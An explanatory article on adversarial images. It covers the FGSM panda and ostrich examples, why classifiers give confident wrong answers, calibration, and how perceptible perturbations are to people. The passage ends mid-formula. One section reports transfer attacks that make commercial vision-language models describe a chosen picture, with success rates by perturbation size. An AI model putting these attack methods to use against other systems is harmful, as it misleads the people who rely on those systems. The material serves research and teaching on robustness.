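# Adversarial images, human perception and machine confidence: why the phenomenon is hard to explain

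## The pictures that made adversarial examples known

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most well-known cases are photographs, and the models are classifiers, which assign an image one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". The designer changes the pixel values of an ordinary photograph by small amounts, which together are called the perturbation. The classifier then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence, while people still recognise the original object. The effect became widely known after 2013, when a group from Google and several other institutions described it in deep neural networks, the layered programs that had recently become good at recognising objects.

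The first adversarial image most newcomers see is a panda. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows three panels in a row, arranged like a sum. The left panel is a photograph of a panda, which Google's image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. A classifier divides 100% among all its labels, and its confidence in a label is the share it gives to that label. The middle panel is a square of coloured static. The right panel looks like the same photograph as the left, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, much higher than its confidence in the correct label for the original.

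The static looks random, but Goodfellow and colleagues computed it from GoogLeNet itself. For every pixel value they worked out whether an increase or a decrease would raise the network's error on the correct label, kept only the direction, and moved every value by the same small amount. In symbols, the new image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the photograph, y its correct label, θ the network's internal settings and J the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ records how steeply that error rises or falls with each pixel value. The number ε is the perturbation limit, the most that any pixel value may change, and here every value moves by the full amount. A photograph has so many pixel values that steps of this size can add up to a large change in the output. When GoogLeNet received the static alone, it labelled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with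 8.2% confidence.

Nothing in the formula mentions a gibbon. It pushes the image away from "panda", and "gibbon" is simply where the image ended up.

TensorFlow's tutorial for programmers, *Adversarial example using FGSM*, introduces the panda as one of the most famous adversarial images, and OpenAI used it to demonstrate the subject in a public explanation. Twelve years after the figure appeared, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses a panda as its first example.

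### The ostriches of 2013

The earlier pictures came from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started by choosing a wrong label l, called the target class. They then looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the classifier assign l to x + r, where x is the original photograph, while keeping every pixel value within its permitted range. Finding the exact solution is infeasible for a deep network, so they approximated it. They used an optimisation program to reduce a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error on the target class, and adjusted the weight until the label switched with as little change as they could manage.

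Szegedy and colleagues ran this on AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, with "ostrich" as the target class. Each row of the figure shows a photograph that AlexNet had classified correctly, the change made to it, and the altered photograph. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich, Struthio camelus". Szegedy and colleagues said they had drawn the examples at random and had not selected the best ones afterwards. They also reported that they had found an adversarial example close to the original for every network and every sample they studied.

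The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 levels out of 255. As the paper defines it for its other experiments, distortion is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared change per pixel. Some pixels in the ostrich images may therefore have changed by much more than 1.7 levels, so the figure is not directly comparable with a perturbation limit.

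Szegedy and colleagues made three different claims about whether people could see the change. They called the perturbation "hardly perceptible" in their abstract and "imperceptible" in their introduction, and later described the adversarial examples as visually hard to distinguish from the originals. They supported these claims with the pictures and a link to full-resolution copies, but did not test them with a panel of viewers. When Goodfellow and colleagues summarised the result a year later, they called the differences "indistinguishable to the human eye".

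The same paper contains adversarial examples with much larger perturbations. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the average distortion that reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0% ranged from 0.058 to 0.14 depending on the classifier, or roughly 15 to 36 levels out of 255. Adversarial perturbations of about 15 and 17 levels made two of the neural networks fail on every digit, but random noise with a standard deviation of about 26 levels caused no errors in either. When Szegedy and colleagues raised the noise until people could hardly read the digits, the classifier still got 51% of them right. The failures therefore depend far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

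Szegedy and colleagues also used the digits to make the first measurements of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to mislead another. They made examples for one classifier and tested them on the others. Examples made for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer caused errors on 20.3% of digits in a network with 100 units in each, and examples made for the smaller network caused errors on 6.6% in the larger. Larger random noise had caused no errors in either network, so even the 6.6% rate is hard to attribute to the mere presence of a disturbance. Between two simple linear classifiers that differed only in a training penalty, the rate reached 87.1%. Examples also transferred between networks trained on separate sets of digits. Still, most examples did not transfer between the 100-unit and 200-unit networks, so "adversarial examples transfer" is true only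 as a general tendency.

### What the panda figure hides

A reader who glances at the panda figure is likely to compare the first and third panels, see no difference, and conclude that the perturbation is invisible. The middle panel complicates this, because it does not show the perturbation at the strength at which Goodfellow and colleagues applied it. The multiplier printed beside it is .007, so only about one part in 143 of the static went into the photograph. (The ostrich figure magnifies its differences as well, by a factor of 10.)

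The perturbation of .007 is most likely about 0.9 of a pixel level. An ordinary image file uses 8 bits for each colour value and stores it as a whole number from 0 to 255. GoogLeNet works on real numbers, so the size of the perturbation in pixel levels depends on the range to which the software converts those 256 levels. If the range runs from −1 to 1, one level is 2/255, or about 0.0078, and the perturbation is about 0.9 of a level. If it runs from 0 to 1, one level is about 0.0039 and the perturbation is about 1.8 levels. The first range is more likely because Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in the caption that .007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto also treat the step as just under 1/2⁷, or about 0.0078.

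An 8-bit file cannot record nine tenths of a level. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that one cannot save the panda's perturbation in a standard 8-bit PNG file. Goodfellow writes in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article meant to correct misconceptions, that he and his colleagues applied the change to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and that it was too small to alter the 8-bit version they published.

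That last statement does not follow from the size of the change. Software that rounds to the nearest whole number would turn a change of 0.9 of a level into a full level, and software that drops the fraction would lose the increases but turn the decreases into full levels. Goodfellow's remark is better taken as testimony about how the published figure was made. If it is correct, the first and third panels are the same picture as they appear in print and on screens, so a reader's failure to tell them apart does not show whether people can see adversarial perturbations.

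None of this makes the underlying result doubtful. Carlini and Wagner (2017) caused Inception v3, another Google classifier, to misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one level out of 255 that an ordinary file can store. They added that such changes are impossible to detect visually. That is plausible for a one-level change, but it is a claim about human eyesight and needs evidence.

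Later accounts tend to omit these qualifications. *Convolutional neural networks*, a review article for radiologists, reprints the panda with a caption stating that the label changed "without a visible change to a human". Slides for the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 5* (2024) label the middle panel "Noise". The word usually suggests something random, but Szegedy and colleagues had found random disturbances to be much less effective than adversarial ones.

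### Two mistaken definitions

Elsayed and colleagues adopted a definition in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Pictures like these easily suggest a narrower definition, in which the image looks unchanged to people and a machine gets it wrong. Elsayed and colleagues had to reject that narrower definition before they could test whether adversarial images mislead people. They identified two common misunderstandings, that adversarial examples must be imperceptible and that the machine must depart from human judgement.

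One definition counts an image as adversarial whenever the model's label differs from the label a person would give. If f(x) is the model's answer and h(x) is the person's, the condition is f(x) ≠ h(x). Testing whether a person can be fooled means putting the person in the model's place, so the condition becomes h(x) ≠ h(x), which is never true. People would then be immune to adversarial examples by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Elsayed and colleagues used prime numbers to illustrate the difference between a mistake and a disagreement. A program that decides whether a number is prime should give the correct answer, and it makes no mistake when it contradicts a hurried person who has guessed wrong.

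They admitted that the correct answer is harder to define for photographs, because an altered photograph no longer records an actual scene. Their working assumption was that the correct label is the one people gave the clean photograph, and that a small perturbation does not change it. The standard is still human judgement, but of a different image and made without time pressure, so a person who sees the altered image briefly can give a different label. The assumption becomes less secure as perturbations grow, because with a large enough perturbation the designer has in effect drawn a new object.

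Elsayed and colleagues made a similar argument about imperceptibility. If a perturbation must be imperceptible to count as adversarial, they reasoned, it can never fool a person, because a change in how someone classifies an image is already a change in what that person perceives. This may not hold if "imperceptible" means only that a viewer cannot tell which of two images was altered. Such a viewer might still lean slightly towards a different label when forced to choose, and whether this happens is a question for experiment. Even in this narrower sense, the requirement would exclude every perturbation that people can notice, including the ones in Elsayed and colleagues' own experiment. They used a perturbation limit of 32 levels, chosen to be noticeable on the screen, and found that the perturbations swayed people who saw each image for a fraction of a second.

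Researchers had never followed the stricter definition in practice. In the paper with the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues also reported adversarial digits with ε = .25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 levels out of 255. They defended so large a value by saying that people can read the digits without difficulty. They required the right answer to stay the same, and did not suggest that the change was invisible.

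In his article on misconceptions, Goodfellow argued that people are not affected by the same adversarial examples as machines. He reasoned that if brains made the same kind of mistakes, the examples would transfer to people, who would experience them as optical illusions. This argument rests on observation rather than on definitions, so new observations could overturn it. He later co-authored the experimental study by Elsayed and colleagues.

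### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

GoogLeNet and AlexNet are museum pieces by now. The effect has nonetheless persisted in vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, altered photographs so that commercial models would describe a different, chosen picture. They had no access to the models' internals and relied on transfer. With a perturbation limit of 16 levels and 100 pairs of images, they succeeded in 97% of cases on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, 61% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 60% on its GPT-6 Astra. In a repetition with 1,000 pairs the rates for the two OpenAI models were 52% and 53%. Models from 2025 did no better: the rate was 98% on OpenAI's o3 and between 96% and 100% on GPT-5. A separate set of runs shows how strongly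 success depends on the limit:

| Perturbation limit (levels out of 255) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 20% | 19% | 57% | 20% |
| 8 | 44% | 51% | 49% | 98% | 69% |
| 16 | 68% | 64% | 58% | 100% | 94% |

Zhao and colleagues measured these rates on their own attack, using a language model to judge whether each description was close enough to the chosen picture. By a stricter measure, which requires every keyword that people had assigned to that picture, the rate in the main test falls to 20% on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A limit of 16 levels is also about eighteen times the size of the panda perturbation. But Goodfellow and colleagues could compute their perturbation from GoogLeNet itself, so the low rates at 4 levels do not show that the newer models would resist someone with the same access. The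 ability to reason about an image does not seem to offer much protection either. In some of o3's responses, the written reasoning mentioned suspicious artefacts in the image, but the final description still matched the chosen picture.

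## How a tiny change produces a confident wrong answer

An image classifier turns pixel values into percentages by arithmetic alone. Anyone who has the network's internal settings can calculate how each pixel value affects the result, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues produced the static in the panda figure. The same arithmetic can give a wrong answer 99% confidence, so the percentage is a poorer guide to reliability than it seems.

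### From pixels to a percentage

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by weights set during training and adds up the products. It does this many times, using different weights for each sum. The network then applies a simple rule to every sum, usually ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The next layer forms weighted sums of the results, and so on until the last layer, which produces one number for each label on the classifier's list. This number, called the label's logit, is a raw score that can be negative and has no upper limit.

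A formula called softmax converts the logits into percentages. If zₖ is the logit of label k, the share for that label is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over every label on the list. The exponential makes all the scores positive, and the division makes the shares add up to 100%. The highest share is the classifier's confidence in its answer.

A classifier with three labels might produce logits of 5, 3 and 0. The exponentials are about 148, 20 and 1, so the shares are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. If all three logits rose by 10, the shares would stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Each additional point of lead over a rival multiplies the ratio of the two shares by e, or about 2.7, so a lead of 2 gives a ratio of about 7 to 1 and a lead of 10 gives about 22,000 to 1. With only two labels, a lead of 2 gives the leading label a share of 88%,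 and a lead of about 9.2 gives it 99.99%.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began their explanation with a classifier in which each label's score, or logit, is a weighted sum of the pixel values. With two labels, only the difference between the logits matters, and that difference is also a weighted sum, with weights w. A perturbation η changes it by w · η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the most damaging choice is to move every value by the full ε, down where a higher value favours the right label and up where it favours the wrong one, so that every change pushes the difference towards the wrong label. The total shift is εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixel values even when ε stays the same.

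Suppose, as an invented example, that every weight on the score difference has an absolute size of 0.02 and that pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. The right label leads by 2, which gives it a probability of 88%. Changing each of the 150,528 pixel values by one step in the most damaging direction shifts the difference by 150,528 × 0.02 ÷ 255, or about 11.8. The right label then trails by 9.8, and the classifier assigns a probability of 99.99% to the wrong label.

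If a coin toss determines the direction of each change instead, the effects mostly cancel out. The typical shift is then √150,528 × 0.02 ÷ 255, or about 0.03, and confidence in the right label stays at about 88%. Aligned changes produce a shift nearly 400 times as large as random changes of the same size. The table adds two variations.

| Pixel values in the image | Absolute weight | One-level change | Lead of the right label afterwards | Confidence in the right label |
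|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 0.02 | none | 2 | 88% |
| 150,528 | 0.02 | random directions | about 2 | about 88% |
| 150,528 | 0.02 | aligned | −9.8 | under 0.01% |
| 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.02 | aligned | 1.8 | 85% |
| 150,528 | 0.002 | aligned | 0.8 | 69% |

A one-level change has little effect on the small image because it has too few pixel values, and little effect even on the large one if the weights are much smaller. The argument therefore assumes that the average weight does not shrink in proportion as images grow. If it did, εmn would stay constant, and a large photograph would be no more vulnerable than a small one.

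The example also helps to explain why the wrong answer comes with such high confidence. The two labels tie when the designer moves each value by only about a sixth of a level, or moves 25,500 of the 150,528 values by one whole level. Stopping just past the tie would give the wrong label slightly more than 50% confidence. Using the full limit moves the score far beyond the tie, so the high confidence partly reflects the designer's decision to keep going.

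Goodfellow and colleagues tested the simple case on real data by training logistic regression, a two-label classifier of this kind, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every pixel value up or down by about 64 levels, in the direction given by the weights. The pattern of increases and decreases did not obviously resemble the difference between a 3 and a 7.

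A deep network has no single set of weights that leads from pixels to logits, so they used the gradient instead. Close to a photograph x, a perturbation η changes the training error J by approximately η · ∇ₓJ, which has the same form as w · η. Moving every value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient therefore does the most damage, and this is what they did with the panda. They called this the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training, also yields ∇ₓJ with little computation. The method finds the worst possible perturbation within the limit exactly for logistic regression and approximately for a deep network.

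The approximation was good enough to cause confident errors. With the same limit of about 64 levels, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9%, but with a lower average confidence of 79.3%. Training on random changes gave little protection against aligned ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a deep network on digits with the full limit randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits. They also found that, as they varied ε for one digit, the logits changed along nearly straight segments and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of values, consistent with the linear argument.

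Some kinds of classifier are less confident when they fail. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives an image lower scores the farther it is from certain central points. The one that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on unaltered digits. But such networks generalise badly, and the deeper versions that resisted perturbations could not even fit their training data well.

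### Where real networks depart from the linear picture

Before softmax, a ReLU network is piecewise linear. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) describe how such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the weights change from one region to the next. The linear argument would be exact if a photograph and its adversarial version always lay in the same region.

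Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found that the straight line from an image to its fast gradient sign version crossed many of a network's linear regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* describes their algorithm, which locates every region boundary on the line between two images. They applied it to networks that classify digits and small colour photographs. For digits and an ordinarily trained network, the median line in the adversarial direction had 1.36 times as many regions per unit length as a line in a random direction.

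Many crossings would barely weaken the linear explanation if the weights hardly changed from one region to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. They concluded that this falsified the explanation's fundamental assumption.

They did falsify the strict version, in which one set of weights holds all the way from the photograph to the adversarial example, but not a looser one. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that a perturbation only needs to point in roughly the same direction as the gradient. The method often succeeds even though it misjudges the size of the effect. The linear argument explains well how thousands of tiny changes can have a large joint effect, but it is a poor way to calculate what a particular deep network will answer, so the 99.99% in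 the worked example is not a prediction for GoogLeNet.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared ordinary networks with robust models, which learn from perturbed images so that small changes alter their answers less often. The same change in the input crossed up to five times fewer regions in the robust models, so they were more linear than ordinary networks. This is a problem for the claim that networks fail because they are too linear. The last row of the table suggests that the two findings could be compatible, because a score that follows a straight line still changes little with a small change in the input if the slope is shallow. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer regions makes a network robust or merely accompanies robustness.

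A network trained to resist adversarial images can still be confident when it gets them wrong. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a deep network on adversarial digits, its error rate on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

### A share among the listed labels

Softmax divides 100% among the labels on the list, whatever the picture contains. The list has no label for "none of these" unless the designers add one. In the example with logits of 5, 3 and 0, removing the top label would raise the runner-up from 12% to 95%, even though the picture and the runner-up's logit would be unchanged.

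Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels such as "frog" and "truck", and then gave it photographs of house numbers. None of the ten labels was right, but the network's average confidence in its answers was 80%. On adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, with a perturbation limit of about 26 levels, its average confidence rounded to 100%, compared with 95% on the unaltered photographs. A safeguard that treated low confidence as a warning sign would have passed the adversarial images more readily than the unaltered ones.

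In the best-known demonstration, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) described "fooling images", patterns that look meaningless to people but that a classifier labels with high confidence. They produced most of them with an evolutionary algorithm. The program kept the best image for each label, made random alterations, and replaced the current best whenever a new image received higher confidence for that label. One version altered pixels separately and produced images resembling television static. Another altered a small formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetrical and repeating patterns.

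Within 50 generations, both versions produced images for every digit that a handwritten-digit network classified with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which has 1,000 labels, was harder to fool. Static images reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although confidence passed 99% for 45 labels. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped the program would produce recognisable objects. Some patterns do contain features of the labelled object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", and people in later experiments tried to guess which labels the machine had given.

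The dog and cat labels were among the hardest to fool, and one of the explanations Nguyen and colleagues offered follows from softmax. ImageNet, the photograph collection on which AlexNet was trained, has separate labels for many breeds. An image that raises the logit for "Japanese spaniel" tends to raise the logit for "Blenheim spaniel" too, so the two labels split the percentage. An equally dog-like image would get a higher percentage if the list had a single label for dogs.

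Nguyen and colleagues tried to remedy the problem by adding a label for nonsense. They retrained AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images under a 1,001st label, and its median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also gave the new label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of formula as the fooling images. It had apparently learned to detect the drawing method more than the absence of an object. The remedy failed altogether with the digit network. After 15 rounds of retraining, the program still found new fooling images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

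The lack of a "none of these" label is also only part of the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a deep network trained on digits, and counted an error whenever any digit received more than 50%. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They then replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each digit, so that the network could reject all ten. The error rate fell only to 68%. An RBF network made no errors on the same noise. The deep network's scores are evidently too high for inputs unlike its training data, even before softmax turns them into shares.

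Hein and colleagues proved that when almost any input x to a ReLU network is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually stays within a single region of the network, where each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two labels have identical weights in that region, one logit's lead over the others keeps growing, and the network's confidence in that label approaches 100%. The proof does not depend on what the input depicts.

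Pixel values cannot grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled random noise up until their networks gave it 99.9% confidence, then clipped every pixel value to the range allowed in a valid image. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the training data, still received more than 95% confidence. When they trained networks to assign equal confidence to every class, both on noise and on the nearby variants that drew the most confidence, that figure fell to 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network and to 50.2% for a network trained on house numbers. The new training did not lower confidence on all unfamiliar images. On photographs from a related collection with different labels, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 76% under both kinds of training.

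### Confidence and accuracy

A percentage would still be useful if it matched how often the classifier is right. This match is called calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, among 100 answers that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this by sorting a network's answers into 15 bands of confidence and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each. Their main measure, the expected calibration error, is

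ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where Bₘ is the set of answers in band m and n is the total number of answers. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each band weighted by its number of answers.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, LeNet, an older and smaller design, had a calibration error of 4.85%. A 110-layer network classified the images more accurately but had a calibration error of 16.53%, mostly because it was overconfident. Calibration also worsened when Guo and colleagues made networks wider or reduced the penalty on large weights. They offered a plausible mechanism but did not claim to have proved the cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can further reduce the loss it is trained to minimize only by raising its confidence. In one run, the probabilities got worse during this late phase,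 while the share of wrong labels on new images fell from 29% to 27%.

They recommended a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before softmax. Researchers choose T using images kept out of training. A T above 1 brings the shares closer together without changing which label comes first. The method reduced the calibration error of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. A later survey, *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), still described it as giving good calibration with minimal computation.

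Temperature scaling does little against adversarial examples. In the worked example, a T of 2 would halve the deficit from 9.8 to 4.9. The wrong label would still receive 99.3%, while confidence in the unaltered photograph would fall from 88% to 73%. Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to choose T come from the same source as the images classified later, and an image designed to cause an error breaks that assumption. Hein and colleagues noted that the method also cannot fix overconfidence far from the training data, because a lead that grows without limit still does so after division by T.

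The numbers from 2017 describe the networks of that time and are not estimates for current ones. Researchers still study the method, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) examines its elementary mathematical properties. Recent work has also found a problem that calibration scores cannot detect. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reversed the usual procedure and made large changes to an image while keeping the classifier's original, correct label. On CIFAR-10, the largest changes had a root mean square of about 74 levels and turned the pictures into coloured noise. The classifier still kept the original label every time, with confidence close to 100%.

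The expected calibration error on these images was close to zero because the classifier was almost 100% confident and, by the original labels, 100% correct. Detectors that look for low confidence flagged none of the images. A second network, trained separately, recognised only 48.5% of them, which suggests that much of the visible content had gone. Borji's direct evidence about people comes from a pilot with five participants, too few to say precisely how much of the content they could still recognise. The calibration result doesn't depend on that pilot, because the formula only compares confidence with accuracy on the test images, whether or not a person could name anything in them.

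### How people read a machine's confidence

Guo and colleagues wrote that good confidence estimates would help users decide when to trust a network, because people have a natural intuition for probabilities. They did not test this on users. The person looking at the panda figure doesn't know about the fixed list or GoogLeNet's calibration, and could easily read "99.3% confidence" as a 99.3% chance that the answer is right.

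Users of vision-language models seldom face that problem, because these models usually answer in words and show no percentage, so users can judge confidence only from the wording. The models still use softmax, but they use it to assign probabilities to possible next pieces of text.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well people judge a machine's reliability from wording alone. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with answers from a language model. Some participants saw difficult multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. They read each answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that it was correct. The researchers could extract the model's own confidence from its internal probabilities, but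 did not show it to participants.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a correct and an incorrect answer were compared at random, participants rated the correct one as more likely to be right about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. The default explanations therefore left out useful information that was present in the models' internal confidence.

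A second experiment, with 179 participants, varied the wording and length of the explanations. People lowered their estimates when they read phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure". They gave higher estimates after longer explanations, although the added length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They selected these responses from existing data and did not test matched wording on new users, so the result only suggests what such wording might achieve.

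The study used text questions and older language models, and no participant saw a percentage from a machine. It is good evidence that fluent wording can lead people to trust a model more than its accuracy justifies, but only indirect evidence about how a newcomer interprets the number printed under an adversarial image. The participants had little independent knowledge to rely on. They chose the same answer as the model in 82% of the multiple-choice responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on those questions.

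## Measuring visibility without asking people

Most papers on adversarial images report a distance between the original and the altered image, and treat a small distance as evidence that people would not notice the change, without testing this on viewers. A program that searches for a perturbation may compare thousands of candidate images, and training a robust model requires a constant supply of new adversarial examples, so both need a measure that a computer can evaluate quickly. Evidence that these distances match human perception is scarce. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used such distances. About a fifth of the 27 assumed a good match with human perception without giving evidence, half used the distances because other papers did, and the rest offered no justification.

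### Three measures of size

The usual distances belong to one family, the Lp norms. If a perturbation changes the i-th pixel value by δᵢ, its size is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 2, this is the ordinary straight-line distance, L2. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the distance becomes L∞, the largest change to any single value. L0 is the number of values that changed. The perturbation limit ε is a cap on L∞.

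Take a grey patch of 5 by 5 pixels with one value per pixel, and change it in two ways.

| Measure | Every pixel changes by 8 levels | One pixel changes by 40 levels |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 8 | 40 |
| L2 | √(25 × 8²) = 40 | √(40²) = 40 |
| L0 | 25 | 1 |

The single-pixel change is five times as large by L∞, equally large by L2 and far smaller by L0. None of the measures depends on where the changes fall or whether they raise or lower the values. Raising all 25 values by 8 makes the patch slightly lighter, and alternately raising and lowering them by 8 produces a fine checkerboard, but all three measures are the same for both. L2 grows with the number of pixel values. Dividing it by the square root of that number gives the root mean square used for the ostrich images, which is 8 levels for both changes in the table.

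### What the eye responds to

The eye responds mainly to differences in brightness between neighbouring areas, and its sensitivity to contrast depends on how fine the pattern is. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-and-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field. Sensitivity is highest at a few cycles per degree and falls steeply for finer patterns. At around 50 or 60 cycles per degree, most people see only an even grey. On a screen with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide, stripes one pixel wide come to about 10 cycles per degree at 30 cm, 21 at 60 cm and 52 at 150 cm. An invisible perturbation can therefore become visible when the viewer leans forward or enlarges the picture.

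Equal steps in pixel value also produce unequal steps in light. On a typical screen, light output is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2, so going from 20 to 28 doubles the light, while going from 220 to 228 adds about 8%. This can make a change in a dark region easier to see, but reflections from a lit room can hide it, and screens differ in how they show the darkest levels. Green supplies roughly 70% of the brightness of a white screen and blue about 7%, but an 8-level change in either is the same size when measured in pixel values.

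Strong detail in a picture also makes weak detail of a similar scale harder to see, an effect called masking. Suppose the pixel values in a patch of clear sky have a standard deviation of 1 level, and those in a patch of grass 30 levels. A perturbation adds 8 levels to some pixels and subtracts 8 from others, without regard to the picture, so L∞ is 8 in both patches. In the sky, neighbouring pixels that were almost identical now differ by up to 16 levels, and a mottled pattern may appear. In the grass, neighbours often differ by 30 or 40 levels already, so the extra variation is hard to see.

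Sen and colleagues asked 42 people to strengthen a change to a photograph step by step until it looked just noticeably different from the original. When the change affected 288 red values scattered over a picture of a cat, the median participant noticed it at 62 levels, compared with 37 when the 288 red values were around the cat's eyes. On the panda photograph, scattered changes to the red values of 288 pixels became noticeable at 57.5 levels. Changes to all three colours of 96 pixels, which also altered 288 values, became noticeable at 31.

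Changes were usually easier to notice when they covered a larger area, but in the panda image, people noticed a change to a central square at 6 levels and a change to the whole image only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspected that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white panda. No Lp norm can reproduce this result, because changing more pixels by the same amount never makes the norm smaller.

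Participants noticed adversarial perturbations that were even smaller. For the fast gradient sign method on the panda, the median threshold works out to about 4 levels per pixel value. For projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total within a limit, the median threshold on a picture of a macaw was a root mean square of about 2 levels. Many studies treat 8 levels as imperceptible. But these participants were looking for a change and could go back to the original, so their thresholds are probably lower than those of someone who sees only the altered picture.

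### Structural similarity and learned distance

The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes some account of masking. It compares two images through small windows, such as 7 by 7 pixels, and averages the results. For each window the score is

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)] · [(2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)] · [(s + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)],

where μ and μ′ are the average pixel values in the two windows, σ and σ′ their standard deviations, and s their covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The first factor compares brightness, the second contrast and the third structure. The constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical images score 1.

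With the usual constants, the invented patch of sky scores about 0.49 and the patch of grass about 0.97. The perturbation is far stronger than the variation in the sky but barely alters the much larger variation in the grass.

SSIM can still score similar images low and different images high, as a few examples in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) show. A photograph of a horse and a slightly shifted and rotated copy scored only 0.36, although they look much alike. Two portraits, one with the face of the actor Judi Dench and the other with the face of the actor Daniel Craig, scored 0.95. One of those portraits scored lower, 0.87, against a copy of itself with random noise.

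*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced a different approach, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). A computer runs both images through a network that has already learned to classify photographs, and compares the network's internal responses instead of the pixels. Roughly, the distance is

d = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σ w · (a − a′)²,

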